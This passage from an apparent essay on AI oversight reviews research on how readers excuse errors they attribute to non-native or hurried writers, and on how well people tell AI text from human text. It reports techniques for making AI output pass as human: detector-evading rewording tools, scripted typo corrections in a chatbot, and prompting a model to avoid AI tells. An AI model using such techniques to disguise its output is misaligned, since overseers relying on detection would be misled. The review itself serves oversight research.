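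In *Illusions of Ungrammaticality in the Perception of Non-Native Accented Speech*, Wesołek, Gulgowski and colleagues (2023) had 33 Germans and 30 Poles judge sentences in their own language. Both groups more often called a correct sentence ungrammatical when the speaker had a foreign accent, an effect the researchers call "grammatical tinnitus". In *The role of priming in grammatical acceptability judgements*, Constantine, Getty and Fraundorf (2022) found something similar with 65 American students, who rated slightly awkward sentences as less grammatical from a Romanian speaker than from an American one. The study used only one speaker of each kind, so it is hard to rule out something peculiar to those two voices.

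The expectation that makes a real error unsurprising to these listeners can also make a correct sentence sound wrong to them, so they aren't simply being kind. If this also happens with text, a reviewer who has decided that an author writes in a second language may start to find fault with normal sentences, and each imagined fault will seem to confirm her belief.

Errors can also affect where listeners think a speaker comes from. Wesołek and colleagues report that in 2016 Asano and Weber asked people to rate how foreign various speakers of German sounded. Grammatical errors made native speakers sound more foreign but made no difference for speakers who already had an accent. Apparently, once listeners have judged a speaker's origin by accent, errors don't change their judgment. The accented speakers may also have sounded so foreign already that their ratings had little room to rise. An older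 study by Munro and Derwing, however, found that speakers who made more errors got stronger accent ratings.

The native speakers in that experiment are the closer match to AI text. Their voices gave no sign of a foreign background, yet listeners took their bad grammar as a hint of one. A reviewer reading a page has no voice to go by, so an odd phrase may influence her at least as much as the bad grammar influenced those listeners.

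### Supplying what the speaker meant

Listeners sometimes replace a sentence with a better one, which goes further than excusing it. Gibson and colleagues ran three experiments and replicated each one. They found that English speakers more often gave implausible sentences, such as the one about the candle, a sensible reading when the speaker had a foreign accent. The noisy-channel account predicts this if listeners believe that foreign speakers make more errors. Chen and colleagues repeated the work in 2026, confirmed the finding, and extended it to speakers with language disorders.

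The psychologists Fairchild and Papafragou studied sentences that are true but say too little, such as "some of the families received aid" when all of them did. Readers usually find such a sentence odd, because a writer who knew that all the families had received aid would normally say so. According to Rett and White's summary, adults thought such sentences made more sense if the experimenters had told them that a non-native speaker wrote them. They appeared to assume that such a writer leaves things out by accident, because planning a sentence in a second language is hard. Ip and Papafragou (2021), in *The social benefits of being a non-native speaker*, argue more generally that non-native speech sometimes brings a social advantage, despite its many known disadvantages.

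This leniency about omissions may be the most worrying finding here when applied to AI. An evaluator who blames a gap in a report on the writer's struggle with English has no reason to ask what is missing. But this is an inference from experiments on human writers, and those experiments used single sentences, where a reader can see at once what the fuller version would be.

### Doubting what the speaker says

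Listeners can forgive the way someone speaks and still believe them less. In *Why don't we believe non-native speakers?* (Lev-Ari and Keysar, 2010), Americans listened to 45 trivia statements, such as "A giraffe can go without water longer than a camel can", and marked on a 14-centimetre line how true each one seemed. Every participant first recorded a few statements too, to show that the speakers were only reading aloud what the experimenter had given them.

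The 28 people analysed gave statements in a native accent an average truth rating of 7.59 centimetres, compared with 6.95 for a mild foreign accent and 6.84 for a heavy one. The gap between native and foreign accents is about 5% of the line. Lev-Ari and Keysar argue that prejudice can't explain it, because the speakers were only passing on other people's statements. They think that accented speech takes more effort to understand, and that people mistake this effort for a sign that the statement is false. In earlier research, people also rated printed statements as truer when the colours made them easier to read.

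In a second experiment, 27 other participants learned in advance that the study was about whether hard-to-understand speech is less believable. They rated mildly accented statements as highly as native ones (7.52 and 7.47), but still rated heavily accented ones lower, at 6.9. The two experiments differed in procedure, so their ratings can't be compared directly. But the results suggest that explaining away can make people more accurate. Once participants knew that the accent made the speech harder to understand, they seem to have stopped treating that difficulty as evidence about whether a statement was true, at least when the accent was mild.

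Later studies of the effect have had mixed results. Souza and Markman (2013), in *Foreign accent does not influence cognitive judgments*, used nearly the same method with 65 Texan students and found no difference between native, Brazilian and Korean speakers. Adding background noise to a native speaker's statements made them harder to understand but no less believable, though those groups had only 12 to 26 people. Lorenzoni, Faccio and Navarrete (2024), in *Does Foreign-Accented Speech Affect Credibility?*, recorded 20 foreign speakers from 16 countries and tested 60 Italians, each of whom heard either only native or only foreign voices. They also found no loss of credibility, and cite a failed replication in Switzerland. With about 30 people in each group, they could easily have missed an effect as small as the original one.

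By contrast, *Credibility of native and non-native speakers of English revisited* reports a tentative confirmation with 121 non-native listeners. Scientific American's *Confident Tone Overcomes Accent Distrust* describes a Canadian study in which people trusted accented statements less unless the speaker sounded confident.

Studies of Polish accents in Britain disagree. In *Facilitating the processing of foreign accent reduces bias against nonnative speakers*, Grabka and Lev-Ari (2021) played 220 British people eight short stories, read by either British or Polish-accented speakers, then had them rate 50 trivia statements in both accents. People believed the Polish-accented statements less, but hearing the Polish-accented stories first shrank the gap by about a third. Better comprehension of the accent accounted for 90% of that improvement, which fits the idea that the effort of listening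 caused the gap.

Barlow, Beardsley and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of exposure and explicit stereotypes on veracity judgments*, then repeated the study with the same recordings and a preregistered plan. Among 216 British participants, neither the accent nor the stories affected belief. Participants' stereotypes about Polish migrants didn't predict their ratings either. Barlow and colleagues point out that comprehension didn't differ in their study, so listeners may have had no extra effort to misread. The explanation could therefore still be right, but the effect itself looks fragile. If accents do reduce speakers' credibility in this way, the reduction is probably small and limited to listeners who have trouble following them.

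Even if the effect is real, it doesn't contradict the leniency about grammar, because the trivia statements contained no grammatical errors. A listener could overlook a wrong article because she expects it from a foreign speaker, and still doubt the fact stated in the same sentence because the speech was hard to follow.

The two tendencies may not occur together when the text is AI output. A language model's prose is usually easy to read and often sounds confident, so it would require little of the effort that, on Lev-Ari and Keysar's account, makes people doubtful. A reviewer who infers a second-language writer from one odd phrase could therefore excuse the writer's English without becoming more suspicious of the facts.

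### From a voice to a page

In nearly all these experiments, the speaker was a real person with a real accent, so listeners who made allowances for a Turkish or English speaker's grammatical mistakes were right about their cause. An evaluator who makes the same allowance for a language model is wrong about the cause, and experiments on accents can't measure how much harm that does.

*Comprehending semantic and syntactic anomalies in text attributed to an LLM* describes the exception. Researchers recorded ERPs while people read Chinese sentences they were told came from either a language model or a human. In the first of two experiments, errors of meaning produced a smaller N400 but a larger P600 under the language-model label. Readers seem to have partly expected nonsense from a machine, then put more effort into processing it when it appeared. With foreign speakers, the late response to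 nonsense had been smaller or absent. The language-model result is direct evidence about how people process errors they believe an AI made, and it gives some hope that a label keeps readers from overlooking them. It doesn't show what readers would do without a label, or how serious they thought the errors were.

None of these listeners had to work out where the speaker came from, either. They could hear the accent in every word, including the correct ones, and in the British experiments the instructions even mentioned that some speakers might be Polish. Listeners therefore had evidence about the speaker that didn't depend on the errors. The charity reviewer's only evidence is the odd phrase itself, which she excuses because it leads her to infer a second-language writer.

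## Experiments on written errors with a stated cause

Readers can't hear a writer's accent, so researchers who study written errors have to tell them about the writer. They show people the same flawed message, vary what they say about who sent it or how, and compare the reactions. If readers judge the sender less harshly when told about a foreign background or a phone keyboard, they are making allowances for that cause. None of these experiments asked people to review text written by a language model, so applying the results to AI output is an inference. The closest are two studies in which a translation program produced some of the messages.

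### A sender from another culture

In 2010 the psychologists Vignovic and Thompson tested whether readers would excuse a flawed email if they knew that its sender came from a foreign culture. *Attributions in Mobile Computer-Mediated Communication* (Morgan, 2012), a master's thesis that Thompson supervised, reports that readers normally took language errors as a sign that the sender wasn't conscientious, and a very brief email without the usual pleasantries as a sign that the sender was disagreeable and unsociable. Readers who knew about the foreign culture excused the errors but not the brevity. *An eye-tracking study on what receives attention in e-mails* (Rietbergen, 2015) reports that this knowledge reduced most of the negative impressions that the errors had created.

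Business readers make a similar distinction. Wolfe, Shanmugaraj and Sipe (2016), in *Grammatical Versus Pragmatic Error*, showed 169 businesspeople three versions of an email, each with a different kind of error, and asked for their comments. The errors bothered them less when the writer was a non-native speaker of English. Lapses in politeness and tone bothered them more than bad grammar did.

Writing in a second language can explain apparent rudeness as well as grammatical mistakes, but readers seem less likely to excuse the rudeness. *Understanding Cross-lingual Pragmatic Misunderstandings in Email Communication* (Lim, Cosley and Fussell, 2022) reviews research in which second-language writers left out greetings, used the wrong form of address and came across as more direct than native readers expected. One example is a friendly Chinese invitation that translates literally as "Come and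 eat with us, or I will get mad at you!" Readers seem to know that learners make grammatical mistakes, but they seem less aware that learners also have to master tone.

The Spanish listeners in the accent research excused the error that English speakers often make and noticed the one they seldom make. Email readers are apparently less discerning, since they rely on their own assumptions about how a second language affects someone's writing. People who evaluate AI output may have equally patchy ideas about what a language model gets wrong. A model's reports also tend to be courteous, so they would seldom give the kind of offence that the email readers refused to excuse.

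### A sender on a phone

Morgan tested a different excuse, the email signature "Sent from my iPhone". He had 239 Americans read an exchange between two colleagues, Luis and David, who had never met. Luis asked for a meeting, and David replied in either 37 words or 7, with or without misspellings such as "yuo". Half of the replies ended with the signature. Participants then rated David's intelligence and personality on five-point scales.

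The flaws hurt David whether or not he was on a phone. The table shows how far his ratings fell.

| Trait | Flaw | Fall without the phone line | Fall with the phone line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Misspellings | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Conscientiousness | Misspellings | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Agreeableness | Brevity | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| Extraversion | Brevity | 0.48 | 0.45 |

None of the differences between the last two columns was statistically significant. The gap in agreeableness narrowed when the replies came from a phone because readers rated the longer reply slightly lower. The brief reply earned almost the same rating either way (3.11 and 3.12). The experiment was large enough to detect a medium-sized allowance but could have missed a small one.

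Readers noticed the phone line and agreed that David would have found it harder to type, but they didn't count that in his favour. Psychologists call this the *fundamental attribution error*, the tendency to blame someone's character and give too little weight to the circumstances. Morgan compares his result to a 1967 experiment by Jones and Harris, whose participants thought the writers of pro-Castro essays supported Castro, even though they knew the writers hadn't chosen which side to argue.

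Morgan suggests that a writer's foreign culture excused errors and a phone didn't because readers may see a typo on a phone as preventable. David could have reread his seven words before he sent them, but rereading wouldn't help someone who doesn't know that "back round" is wrong. An English spell checker wouldn't catch that error, which comes from the 2010 study, either. This explanation fits Weiner's account, in which people punish a lack of effort but not a lack of ability. It is also possible that a line at the foot of an email is too easy to disregard, or that the two studies' results differ because they used different kinds of error.

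If preventability is the reason, the reviewer from the charity would be more lenient towards an author who learned English late than towards one who typed on a phone. It is harder to predict how the reviewer would treat haste, because Morgan's experiment barely tested it. The line about the phone didn't make readers as a whole picture David as more distracted, though it did have that effect on those with little experience of smartphones.

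The evidence on phones is also mixed. In another experiment, 111 students judged an email sender's credibility, and a mobile signature did reduce the effect of bad grammar on how professional the sender seemed. People may excuse a lack of professionalism more easily than a lack of intelligence or conscientiousness, since professionalism depends partly on what they expect from the medium.

Those expectations have probably changed since researchers ran these experiments, when smartphones were fairly new and people didn't have chatbots to write their emails. Hindi (2026), in *In an age of AI, do typos signal authenticity?*, quotes Nicole Ellison, an expert on online communication, who thinks a typo may now suggest that the writer cared enough to write the message personally. If she is right, a line saying the message was sent from a phone might matter even less today, because the typo itself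 would help the sender.

### A machine as the stated cause

The most informative experiment is also one of the smallest. In *How Beliefs about the Presence of Machine Translation Impact Multilingual Collaborations*, Gao, Xu and colleagues paired 32 native English speakers with native Mandarin speakers in another room. Each pair worked out a route on a map by chat, but their two maps differed slightly, which made some confusion inevitable. Half of the Mandarin speakers typed in English, and the others typed in Chinese, which Google Translate translated into English.

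The experimenters also told half of the English speakers that a machine was translating their partner's messages, and the other half that their partner was writing in English. They assigned these statements independently of whether a machine was actually translating, so some people believed they were reading machine translations when their partner was writing in English, and others believed the reverse. Afterwards, the English speakers rated how much each of 18 possible causes had contributed to any misunderstandings.

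People who believed a translator was involved blamed their partner less (an average of 1.28 out of 7, compared with 1.64) and had a better impression of the partner (5.21, compared with 4.42). Both effects depended on what people believed, whether or not it was true. Both groups blamed the partner little, and overall, people blamed the task itself most.

The participants who mistook machine translations for a person's English were in much the same position as the charity reviewer. They blamed the quality of the messages far less than participants who knew they were reading translations, whose average rating was 5.77 out of 7. Both groups read messages translated by the same program, but believing that a person wrote the English seems to have drawn attention away from the faults in its wording. This is the closest the research on written errors comes to directly testing the effect of an imagined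 author, and it supports the idea that imagining one can hide a machine's part in a problem.

This is only one result, from four groups of about eight people each. The questionnaire also listed machine translation among the messages' faults, so people who knew about the translator had an extra reason to give that category a high score. And every message did come from a person trying to describe a route they had in mind.

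The opposite mistake also distorted judgments. Participants who wrongly believed that a machine was translating rated their partner's English as clearer than participants who knew the partner had typed it (5.69 compared with 4.54), and were more willing to work with the partner again. Gao and colleagues suspect that they had expected garbled translations and were pleasantly surprised. An evaluator who expects little from AI could likewise rate a mediocre report too generously because it is better than she expected.

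Lim and colleagues later ran a larger study, analysing the answers of 225 Americans who spoke only English. Each had read six emails making requests, such as one asking a boss for a week off to attend a wedding. Native English speakers had written two of the emails. Chinese speakers had written two in English and two in Chinese, and Microsoft's Bing translator had translated the Chinese ones into English. One group of readers learned nothing about the senders. A second group learned which senders were non-native speakers and saw Chinese names on their emails. A third group also learned which emails a machine had translated.

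The study measured how readers rated the emails and senders, so it doesn't show whom they blamed for the flaws. When readers learned that a sender was a non-native speaker, they rated the Chinese speakers' emails higher on every measure, including clarity, appropriateness and how much they liked the sender. Averaged over all six emails, readers' willingness to grant the request rose from 4.71 to 5.30 out of 7. Learning about the translation program as well made no further difference (5.37). Lim and colleagues think readers may already have suspected a translation program once they knew the sender was Chinese.

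Readers made allowances for the writer, but knowing that a machine was involved didn't lead them to make any more. This is a little discouraging for people who oversee AI, because the readers in the third group knew which program had produced the odd sentences and still rated them much as if the sender's English were to blame. Every group gave the translated emails the lowest ratings, even though these contained about half as many grammatical errors as the emails that the Chinese speakers had written in English.

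The allowance also made readers more accurate. Readers with no information judged the translated emails to be 1.05 points less polite than the senders, by their own ratings, had meant them to be. Readers who knew that the sender was a non-native speaker were off by only 0.26 points. They had good reason to discount the wording because the emails were translated from polite Chinese originals, whereas a language model's report has no such original.

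### Typos in a chat window

In these email studies, the messages came from a real or fictional person. Studies with chatbots can test whether errors make a machine seem like a person in the first place. Some designers had already planted typos in chatbots built for conversation tests, hoping to make them seem human. In the first results, reported in *I Believe in a Thing Called Bot* (Westerman, Cross and Lindmark, 2018), typos instead made a worse impression. A researcher had secretly played the part of the chatbot.

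Bluvstein, Zhao and Barasch (2024), in *Imperfectly Human*, suspected that the effect of a typo on how human a chatbot seems depends on whether the chatbot corrects it. They built a scripted chatbot called Angela, which typed "helo" and then corrected it to "help", as people do in chats. In one experiment with 518 participants, Angela made two typos and corrected them, made the same typos and left them, or made none. Participants rated how human the chatbot seemed on a seven-point scale, with questions such as whether it would get a joke.

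Angela scored 4.07 with corrected typos, 3.50 with uncorrected ones and 3.45 with none. Typos alone made almost no difference, so the effect depends on the correction. More than a third of the people who saw uncorrected typos couldn't identify them afterwards, but the result stayed the same when the experimenters excluded everyone who failed this check.

Bluvstein and colleagues argue that a correction looks like the work of a mind that monitors what it writes and cares how it comes across. They then tested whether correcting a typo makes an agent seem more human even when people know it is a chatbot. The 386 participants watched an agent either type "esle" and correct it to "else" or spell the word properly. The correction raised the agent's humanness score from 3.14 to 4.97 among participants who didn't know what it was, and from 2.53 to 3.25 among those who knew it was a chatbot. Participants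 also expected the agent to be more helpful when it had corrected itself.

Reviewers of finished reports rarely see anyone correct a typo, so these experiments give little reason to think that a stray misspelling would persuade them that a person wrote the report. The risk is greater in live chat. *Beyond Words*, a 2025 paper on human-like typing, describes an attempt to give ChatGPT similar habits. Someone who watches a chatbot fix its spelling might suppose that it checks its facts with the same care, but Angela's corrections were scripted and involved no checking.

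### When nobody states the cause

In most of these experiments, as in those on discounting, the experimenters told evaluators the cause of the errors. The results show that evaluators make allowances for some causes, and do so more reliably for writing in a second language than for typing on a phone. They don't show that an evaluator who sees an odd phrase will think of a second-language writer without being prompted.

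If anything, the groups that got no information are evidence against the idea that readers make this allowance unprompted. Telling Lim's readers about the sender changed a good deal, but it would have changed little if they had already recognised the Chinese speakers' emails as second-language writing and allowed for it. However, in the group without information, those emails carried English names such as Alex, which would have steered readers away from the right explanation. An AI's report often has no name on it, which might leave readers more room to invent an author who explains its errors.

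Rietbergen came closer to letting readers find the cause themselves. She showed 55 Dutch people an English email signed by either Hannah Griffiths or Alejandra García, with or without five real grammatical errors made by native Spanish speakers. She also tracked their eye movements. Among those who noticed errors, readers of García's email looked at the sender's name more often, while readers of Griffiths's email looked more often at the first error. Rietbergen suggests that Griffiths's readers doubted their own English and checked the error again, while García's readers took the Spanish name as the explanation. If so, García's readers were explaining the errors away as they read. But the name and the errors had no significant effect on how readers rated the email or its author, and with about 14 people per version, the study could easily have missed an effect.

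Readers sometimes come up with a human cause that nobody has mentioned. Bührke, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Is Making Mistakes Human?*, had 228 people book an electric bike through a chatbot. One version introduced itself as Laura, said that it wasn't human and, for some participants, made typos that it didn't correct. The typos made Laura seem less human. In their comments, participants blamed the developer, and one wrote that typing errors "are a sign of unprofessionalism". The typos did come from people, but the researchers had added them deliberately.

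These commenters knew they were dealing with a machine and still blamed its errors on a careless human, whom they didn't forgive. Readers of unexplained emails reacted similarly when they concluded that the sender was careless or not very bright. Perhaps people do tend to picture an author behind a flawed text, but a less sympathetic one than the tired colleague the charity reviewer imagined. The reviewer's attitude could also depend on whether she pictures a colleague or a stranger. Axtell, Moser and McGoldrick (2019) asked lecturers and students about emails that broke social norms and found a "black-sheep effect", in which people judge members of their own group more harshly than outsiders.

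A reviewer who imagines a careless author would not excuse the error and might well send the report back. Her explanation could still mislead her, because she would look for the next mistake where a careless person would make one.

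## Studies that ask readers to tell AI text from human text and say why

Some researchers give readers a mix of AI and human texts, ask who wrote each one, and ask for reasons. The results are direct evidence of how readers judge a text's origin, because a language model wrote some of the texts and nobody told the readers which. Applying the results to the charity reviewer takes some inference, since she isn't looking for AI when she opens the flood report. The studies also provide little evidence of how much readers minded an error, or where they would expect the next one.

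If people tend to explain errors by imagining a human author, they should take errors as a sign that a person wrote the text. Some readers do, but others take them as a sign that a machine wrote it. The models in these studies all date from 2024 or earlier, so the accuracy figures are out of date, though readers' beliefs about errors may have changed more slowly.

### Errors as a sign of a person

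Researchers who run online questionnaires often ask participants to explain an answer in their own words, partly to catch bots. *Detecting The Corruption Of Online Questionnaires By Artificial Intelligence* (Lebrun, Temtsin and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people could still tell human explanations from AI ones. The researchers took ten explanations that people had written for an earlier experiment, in which, for example, a robot car dealer offers a $5,000 car for $700. ChatGPT then answered the same questions, and a program called Undetectable.AI reworded its answers to get them past AI-text detectors. Forty-two students in New Zealand read all 20 texts and guessed whether a person or an AI wrote each one, and they were right 76% of the time.

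When the students explained their decisions afterwards, 22 mentioned grammar and spelling. They tended to take mistakes as a sign of a human author because they thought an AI wouldn't make them. They were right about ChatGPT's original answers, in which the writing checker Grammarly found no mistakes. But it found 13 in the reworded versions, compared with 10 in the texts that people had written. Putting an AI draft through a rewording tool could therefore introduce mistakes that readers take for a person's.

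The students had also rated the quality of every text before they learned that an AI had written some of them. In three of the ten pairs, they rated the AI text higher, and Lebrun and colleagues noted that the human texts in those pairs were informal, with obvious typos and incomplete sentences. The typos probably counted against the writers even though the students had no reason yet to suspect an AI. In this, the students resemble the readers who blamed a careless emailer more than the reviewer who forgave a tired colleague, though three pairs are very little evidence.

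In *Detecting Machine-Generated Texts* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2024), three of the co-authors, all computer science undergraduates, labelled 200 texts as "human", "machine" or "undecided". People had written half of the texts and ChatGPT the other half. The three barely agreed when they worked alone. They then discussed the texts with the other co-authors, without learning the answers, and settled on 85 human, 21 machine and 94 undecided. All the "human" and "machine" labels were correct, but ChatGPT had written 79 of the undecided texts.

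In their notes, the readers treated errors as signs of a human author. They correctly attributed the typo "pisss" in one text to "an inadvertent extra keystroke by a human". They were more cautious about texts without errors, such as a ChatGPT answer about whether sweating causes colds, which they left undecided. This makes sense if AI texts rarely contain typos. A typo is then good evidence of a human author, but the absence of typos is only weak evidence of an AI, because many people also write without them.

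Ji and colleagues' treatment of faulty reasoning is more worrying. They write that human texts may contain occasional logical errors "due to typographical oversights", while those in machine texts are more obvious and harder to explain. That explanation of the human errors is doubtful, since a typo can garble a word but seldom produces a bad argument.

Ji and colleagues also showed that a model can easily produce the errors their annotators associated with people. They asked ChatGPT-4 to write as a beginner in English who makes mistakes. In one text, a man called Tom says he enjoys "coking and reeding" and apologises for his writing, and in another, Li Wei writes "I very love my family". The model invented an author for each text, so a reader wouldn't have to imagine one. The researchers didn't report whether the texts fooled any readers. Because they asked for the mistakes, the examples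 also don't show how often a model writes like this unprompted.

### Errors as a sign of a machine

Casal and Kessler (2023), in *Can linguists distinguish between ChatGPT/AI and human writing?*, tested 72 people who review articles for leading applied linguistics journals. Each read four research abstracts from a pool of eight, half of which GPT-4 had written. The reviewers identified the source only 38.9% of the time, and none of them got all four right. This rate can't be compared with the 50% expected from guessing, because the reviewers could also answer "not sure", which the researchers counted as wrong.

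Seven of the reviewers explained their decisions in interviews. They generally credited an abstract's good features to a person and blamed its bad ones on AI. They took well-connected ideas as a sign of a human author and suspected AI when the text was disjointed. They judged individual sentences the same way. One reviewer, a specialist in second-language acquisition, picked out a sentence about methodology, said "That's something weird to say", and attributed the abstract to AI.

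Because of their training, this reviewer had more reason than most people to think of a second-language writer, but still took an odd phrase as a sign of AI. This may be partly because the reviewers were looking for AI. Published abstracts have also usually been edited, so readers have less reason to expect a learner's phrasing in them than in a charity's internal report.

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, found a similar belief among people with little experience of AI writing. They began with 60 articles, half from publications such as the New York Times and National Geographic, and half written by GPT-4o to the same headlines. Four of the readers never used language models, or didn't use them for writing. Their average confidence was 4 out of 5, but they did little better than guessing, attributing 57% of the AI articles and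 52% of the human articles to AI.

These four thought that people were more likely than AI to write grammatical sentences. They also took fancy words and a neutral tone as signs of AI. If they had read the flood report, its errors might have led them to conclude, correctly but for the wrong reason, that AI wrote it. They would be more likely to misjudge an AI report with no obvious errors, because they would take its good grammar as a sign of a human author.

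### Opposite conclusions from the same kinds of error

In the largest of these studies, *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021), readers drew both conclusions. The researchers recruited 780 people online to judge stories, news articles and recipes. Half compared human texts with texts by GPT-2, an early language model, and the rest compared them with texts by its successor, GPT-3. Each person read five texts. The GPT-2 group was right 57.9% of the time and the GPT-3 group 49.9%, which is no better than chance.

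Readers in the GPT-3 group guessed "human" about two thirds of the time, although only half of the texts were human-written, and they recognised just over a third of GPT-3's texts as AI-written. They seem to have started out expecting a human author, as the charity reviewer did. The New Zealand students guessed "human" only 53% of the time.

Clark and colleagues analysed 150 comments from the GPT-3 group. Readers mentioned spelling, grammar or punctuation in 45 of them, more than any other feature, and used these to justify both "human" and "AI" answers. One wrote that AI usually "has terrible grammer" [sic]. Another thought that no bot could have managed such proper grammar and punctuation. A third saw that a list had no Oxford comma, the optional one before "and", and decided that a person must have written the text because "A computer would know better."

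The wording of the questions may have affected these results. Only readers who chose "definitely human-written" had to say why. The researchers asked everyone else what they would change to make the text seem more human, which invites corrections. A reader who suggested adding commas might not have seen their absence as a sign of machine writing.

The readers in this study also agreed with each other barely more than chance would predict. Jakesch and colleagues (2023) found more of a pattern when they studied job applications, online dating profiles and Airbnb host profiles. According to *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025), only some of the language features that Jakesch's team examined helped predict whether an AI had written a profile, but readers relied on the unhelpful ones too. When many people rely on the same misleading cue, a second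 opinion helps little because the second reader is likely to make the same mistake.

Accuracy varies so widely across these studies that no single figure means much. Lebrun and colleagues compare their 76% with earlier results, including those of Guo's team, whose experts scored 81% and non-experts 48%. Readers in a study by Nov and colleagues correctly identified about 65% of answers to patients' questions, while those in a study by Hämäläinen and colleagues recognised only 40% of the AI-written answers. The studies used different models, kinds of text and readers, so it is hard to say which of these explains the variation.

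### What experience and feedback change

Some people are very good at telling AI text from human text. Russell and colleagues gave 300 articles, in five rounds, to five readers who often used language models for writing and editing. The AI articles came from several models, and the researchers disguised some of them. For the last round, they told OpenAI's o1-Pro model to avoid the signs of AI that the readers had listed. The readers' majority vote was wrong on only one of the 300 articles.

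The experts also disagreed with the four inexperienced readers about grammar. They knew that people make more grammatical mistakes than AI does. They mentioned grammar or punctuation in about a quarter of their explanations, but vocabulary in more than half. They had learned to notice words that AI overuses, such as "testament" and "crucial".

One of the five readers shows how this kind of knowledge can fail. The reader caught 87% of GPT-4o's articles in the first round, but only 17% of o1-Pro's in the fourth and none of the disguised ones in the fifth. o1-Pro used contractions, slang and words like "just" and "actually", which the reader took as signs of a person. The reader mentioned formality in none of their explanations in the second and third rounds, but in 83% in the last. No AI errors were involved, but the mistake is close to the charity reviewer's, because the reader kept associating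 a casual manner with people even when a machine adopted it.

Selection probably accounts for part of the result, which the paper's title attributes to frequent use of ChatGPT. After one reader did very well in a first trial, Russell and colleagues recruited ten more people with similar experience and tested them on five difficult articles. Five passed, and four of those joined the panel after scoring at least 90% on the full set of 60. The study therefore shows how well carefully chosen people can detect AI text, which was its stated aim, but it is much weaker evidence about the average person who writes with AI.

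Milička and colleagues found no link between how often people used AI and how well they recognised AI text. But they asked about any use of AI, whereas the five experts had worked closely with AI prose.

Feedback did improve accuracy in an experiment by Milička and colleagues, in which 254 Czech speakers read 17 pairs of short passages. GPT-4o wrote one passage in each pair and a person wrote the other, both continuing the same original text. Participants who learned after each pair whether they were right got 65.1% correct, compared with 55.4% for those who learned only at the end.

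The two groups were about equally confident on average, but only the group with feedback had good reason to be. In the group without feedback, the answers people felt surest about were wrong more than half the time. A few participants were wrong so consistently that Milička and colleagues think they were following a mistaken rule. Like the group without feedback, the charity reviewer isn't told afterward who wrote each report.

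This experiment also gives some evidence that beliefs about errors affect accuracy. Before they started, participants rated on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that AI produces grammatically correct texts. Among those without feedback, each extra point of agreement raised the odds of a correct answer by 26%. Among those with feedback, the belief made no difference, perhaps because they could correct a wrong belief as they went along. The belief was one of about thirty factors in the analysis, and people who held it may also have differed in other ways.

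The table compares the groups of readers who gave reasons.

| Study | Readers | Result | What readers tended to take errors for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | 390 people recruited online (GPT-3 group) | 49.9% correct | Either |
| Lebrun and colleagues | 42 students | 76% correct | A sign of a person |
| Casal and Kessler | 72 journal reviewers, 7 of them interviewed | 38.9% correct, with "not sure" counted as wrong | A sign of AI |
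| Ji and colleagues | 3 co-authors | 106 of 106 correct, with 94 left undecided | A sign of a person |
| Russell and colleagues | 4 inexperienced readers | About 52% correct | A sign of AI |
| Russell and colleagues | 5 selected experts | 299 of 300 correct by majority vote | A sign of a person |

The groups that took errors as a sign of a person were better at telling AI text from human text. The belief may have helped them, because most AI text in these studies was cleaner than what people write. But people who are familiar with AI writing may both hold this belief and recognise AI by other signs, and we can't tell from the reasons they give whether the belief or the other signs explain their success.

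### Do readers mention a second language or haste?

The charity reviewer imagined someone in a hurry whose first language wasn't English. Clark and colleagues, Lebrun and colleagues, Casal and Kessler, and Ji and colleagues sorted their readers' reasons into categories, but none had a category for either trait. The six most common categories in Russell and colleagues' study don't include one either. So we can't tell from these results how often readers thought of a second-language writer or a hurried one.

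Some readers may have explained away errors by imagining a human author without this showing up in the figures. The researchers mostly sorted comments by the feature of the text they mentioned, such as grammar, vocabulary or structure. If a reader had written "this sounds like a foreigner in a hurry", the researchers would probably have counted it as a comment about grammar or style.

Readers did imagine other kinds of human authors. In Clark and colleagues' study, one person took the word "about" in a recipe that said to marinate apples for "about 30 minutes" as a sign of human uncertainty. Another thought that a text which mentioned being both nervous and excited must have come from a person, since a machine wouldn't care about emotions. Someone else attributed a rambling text to a human because people ramble. The last reader came close to explaining a flaw by imagining an author, though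 a long-winded one, not necessarily foreign or hurried.

Annotators in these studies came closest to blaming haste for an error when they supposed that the extra "s" in "pisss" was an accidental keystroke. But people also hit keys by accident when they aren't rushed.

There is even less evidence that readers explain AI errors by imagining an author writing in a second language. Applied linguists should be among the readers most likely to consider this explanation, and 15 of the 72 journal reviewers specialised in second-language writing. But Casal and Kessler interviewed only seven reviewers, about abstracts that probably contained few learner-like errors. Teachers who grade learners' essays would be a better group to ask.

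Finding out more would take fairly little work, because Russell and colleagues have published their data, which include more than 1,700 judgements with written explanations. Someone could count how often readers mention a trait of the supposed author. However, most people wouldn't expect to find a second-language writer in professional journalism, so a low count wouldn't show that readers of office reports never imagine one.

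### Why stated reasons are weak evidence

Even a good count would show only what readers say about their judgements. The New Zealand experiment lets us check whether their reasons could explain their answers. Suppose a student had labelled every text with a mistake as human and every text without one as AI. Grammarly found mistakes in five of the ten human texts and seven of the ten AI texts, so the student would have identified five human texts and three AI texts correctly, or 8 out of 20 (40%).

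The students got 76% right, so something other than grammar and spelling must have guided most of their judgements, even though more than half of them mentioned these. Vocabulary is a likely candidate, since 32 of the 42 students named it. On one standard measure, the human texts were easy for an 11-year-old to read, while the AI texts were at college level. The calculation assumes that students noticed the same mistakes as Grammarly, but they may have paid more attention to a glaring typo, such as "telling met" in one of the human texts, than to a misplaced full stop.

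The timing of the questions is another problem. The students described their criteria once, after judging all 20 texts. The journal reviewers explained their decisions in interviews up to about a week after the survey, with their earlier answers in front of them. Someone in that position can easily come up with a sensible reason for a decision without remembering what prompted it. The few students who said they had gone by instinct may have given the most accurate account.

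Casal and Kessler also compared the reviewers' reasons with their accuracy. Reviewers who relied on an abstract's coherence were right in two of nine cases, and those who relied on the quality of its sentences were right in three of five. One or two different answers would have removed most of the gap, so these figures are only weak evidence that sentence quality is the better guide.

Readers can also learn to give better reasons without making much better judgements. Clark and colleagues trained some of their participants by showing them three example texts, with the right answers and an explanation of the clues. Afterwards, comments about the form of a text, such as its grammar and style, fell from 47% to 33% of all comments, and comments about its content doubled to 50%. The researchers had hoped for this shift because GPT-3's mistakes were more often in its content. But accuracy rose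 only from 50% to 55%. Another group, which read instructions warning them not to rely on grammar, spelling or style, scored 52%.

For people who oversee AI, this means a reviewer's explanation may not show how she reached her decision. If she says she now checks the facts and ignores the grammar, her decisions may still depend on the grammar.

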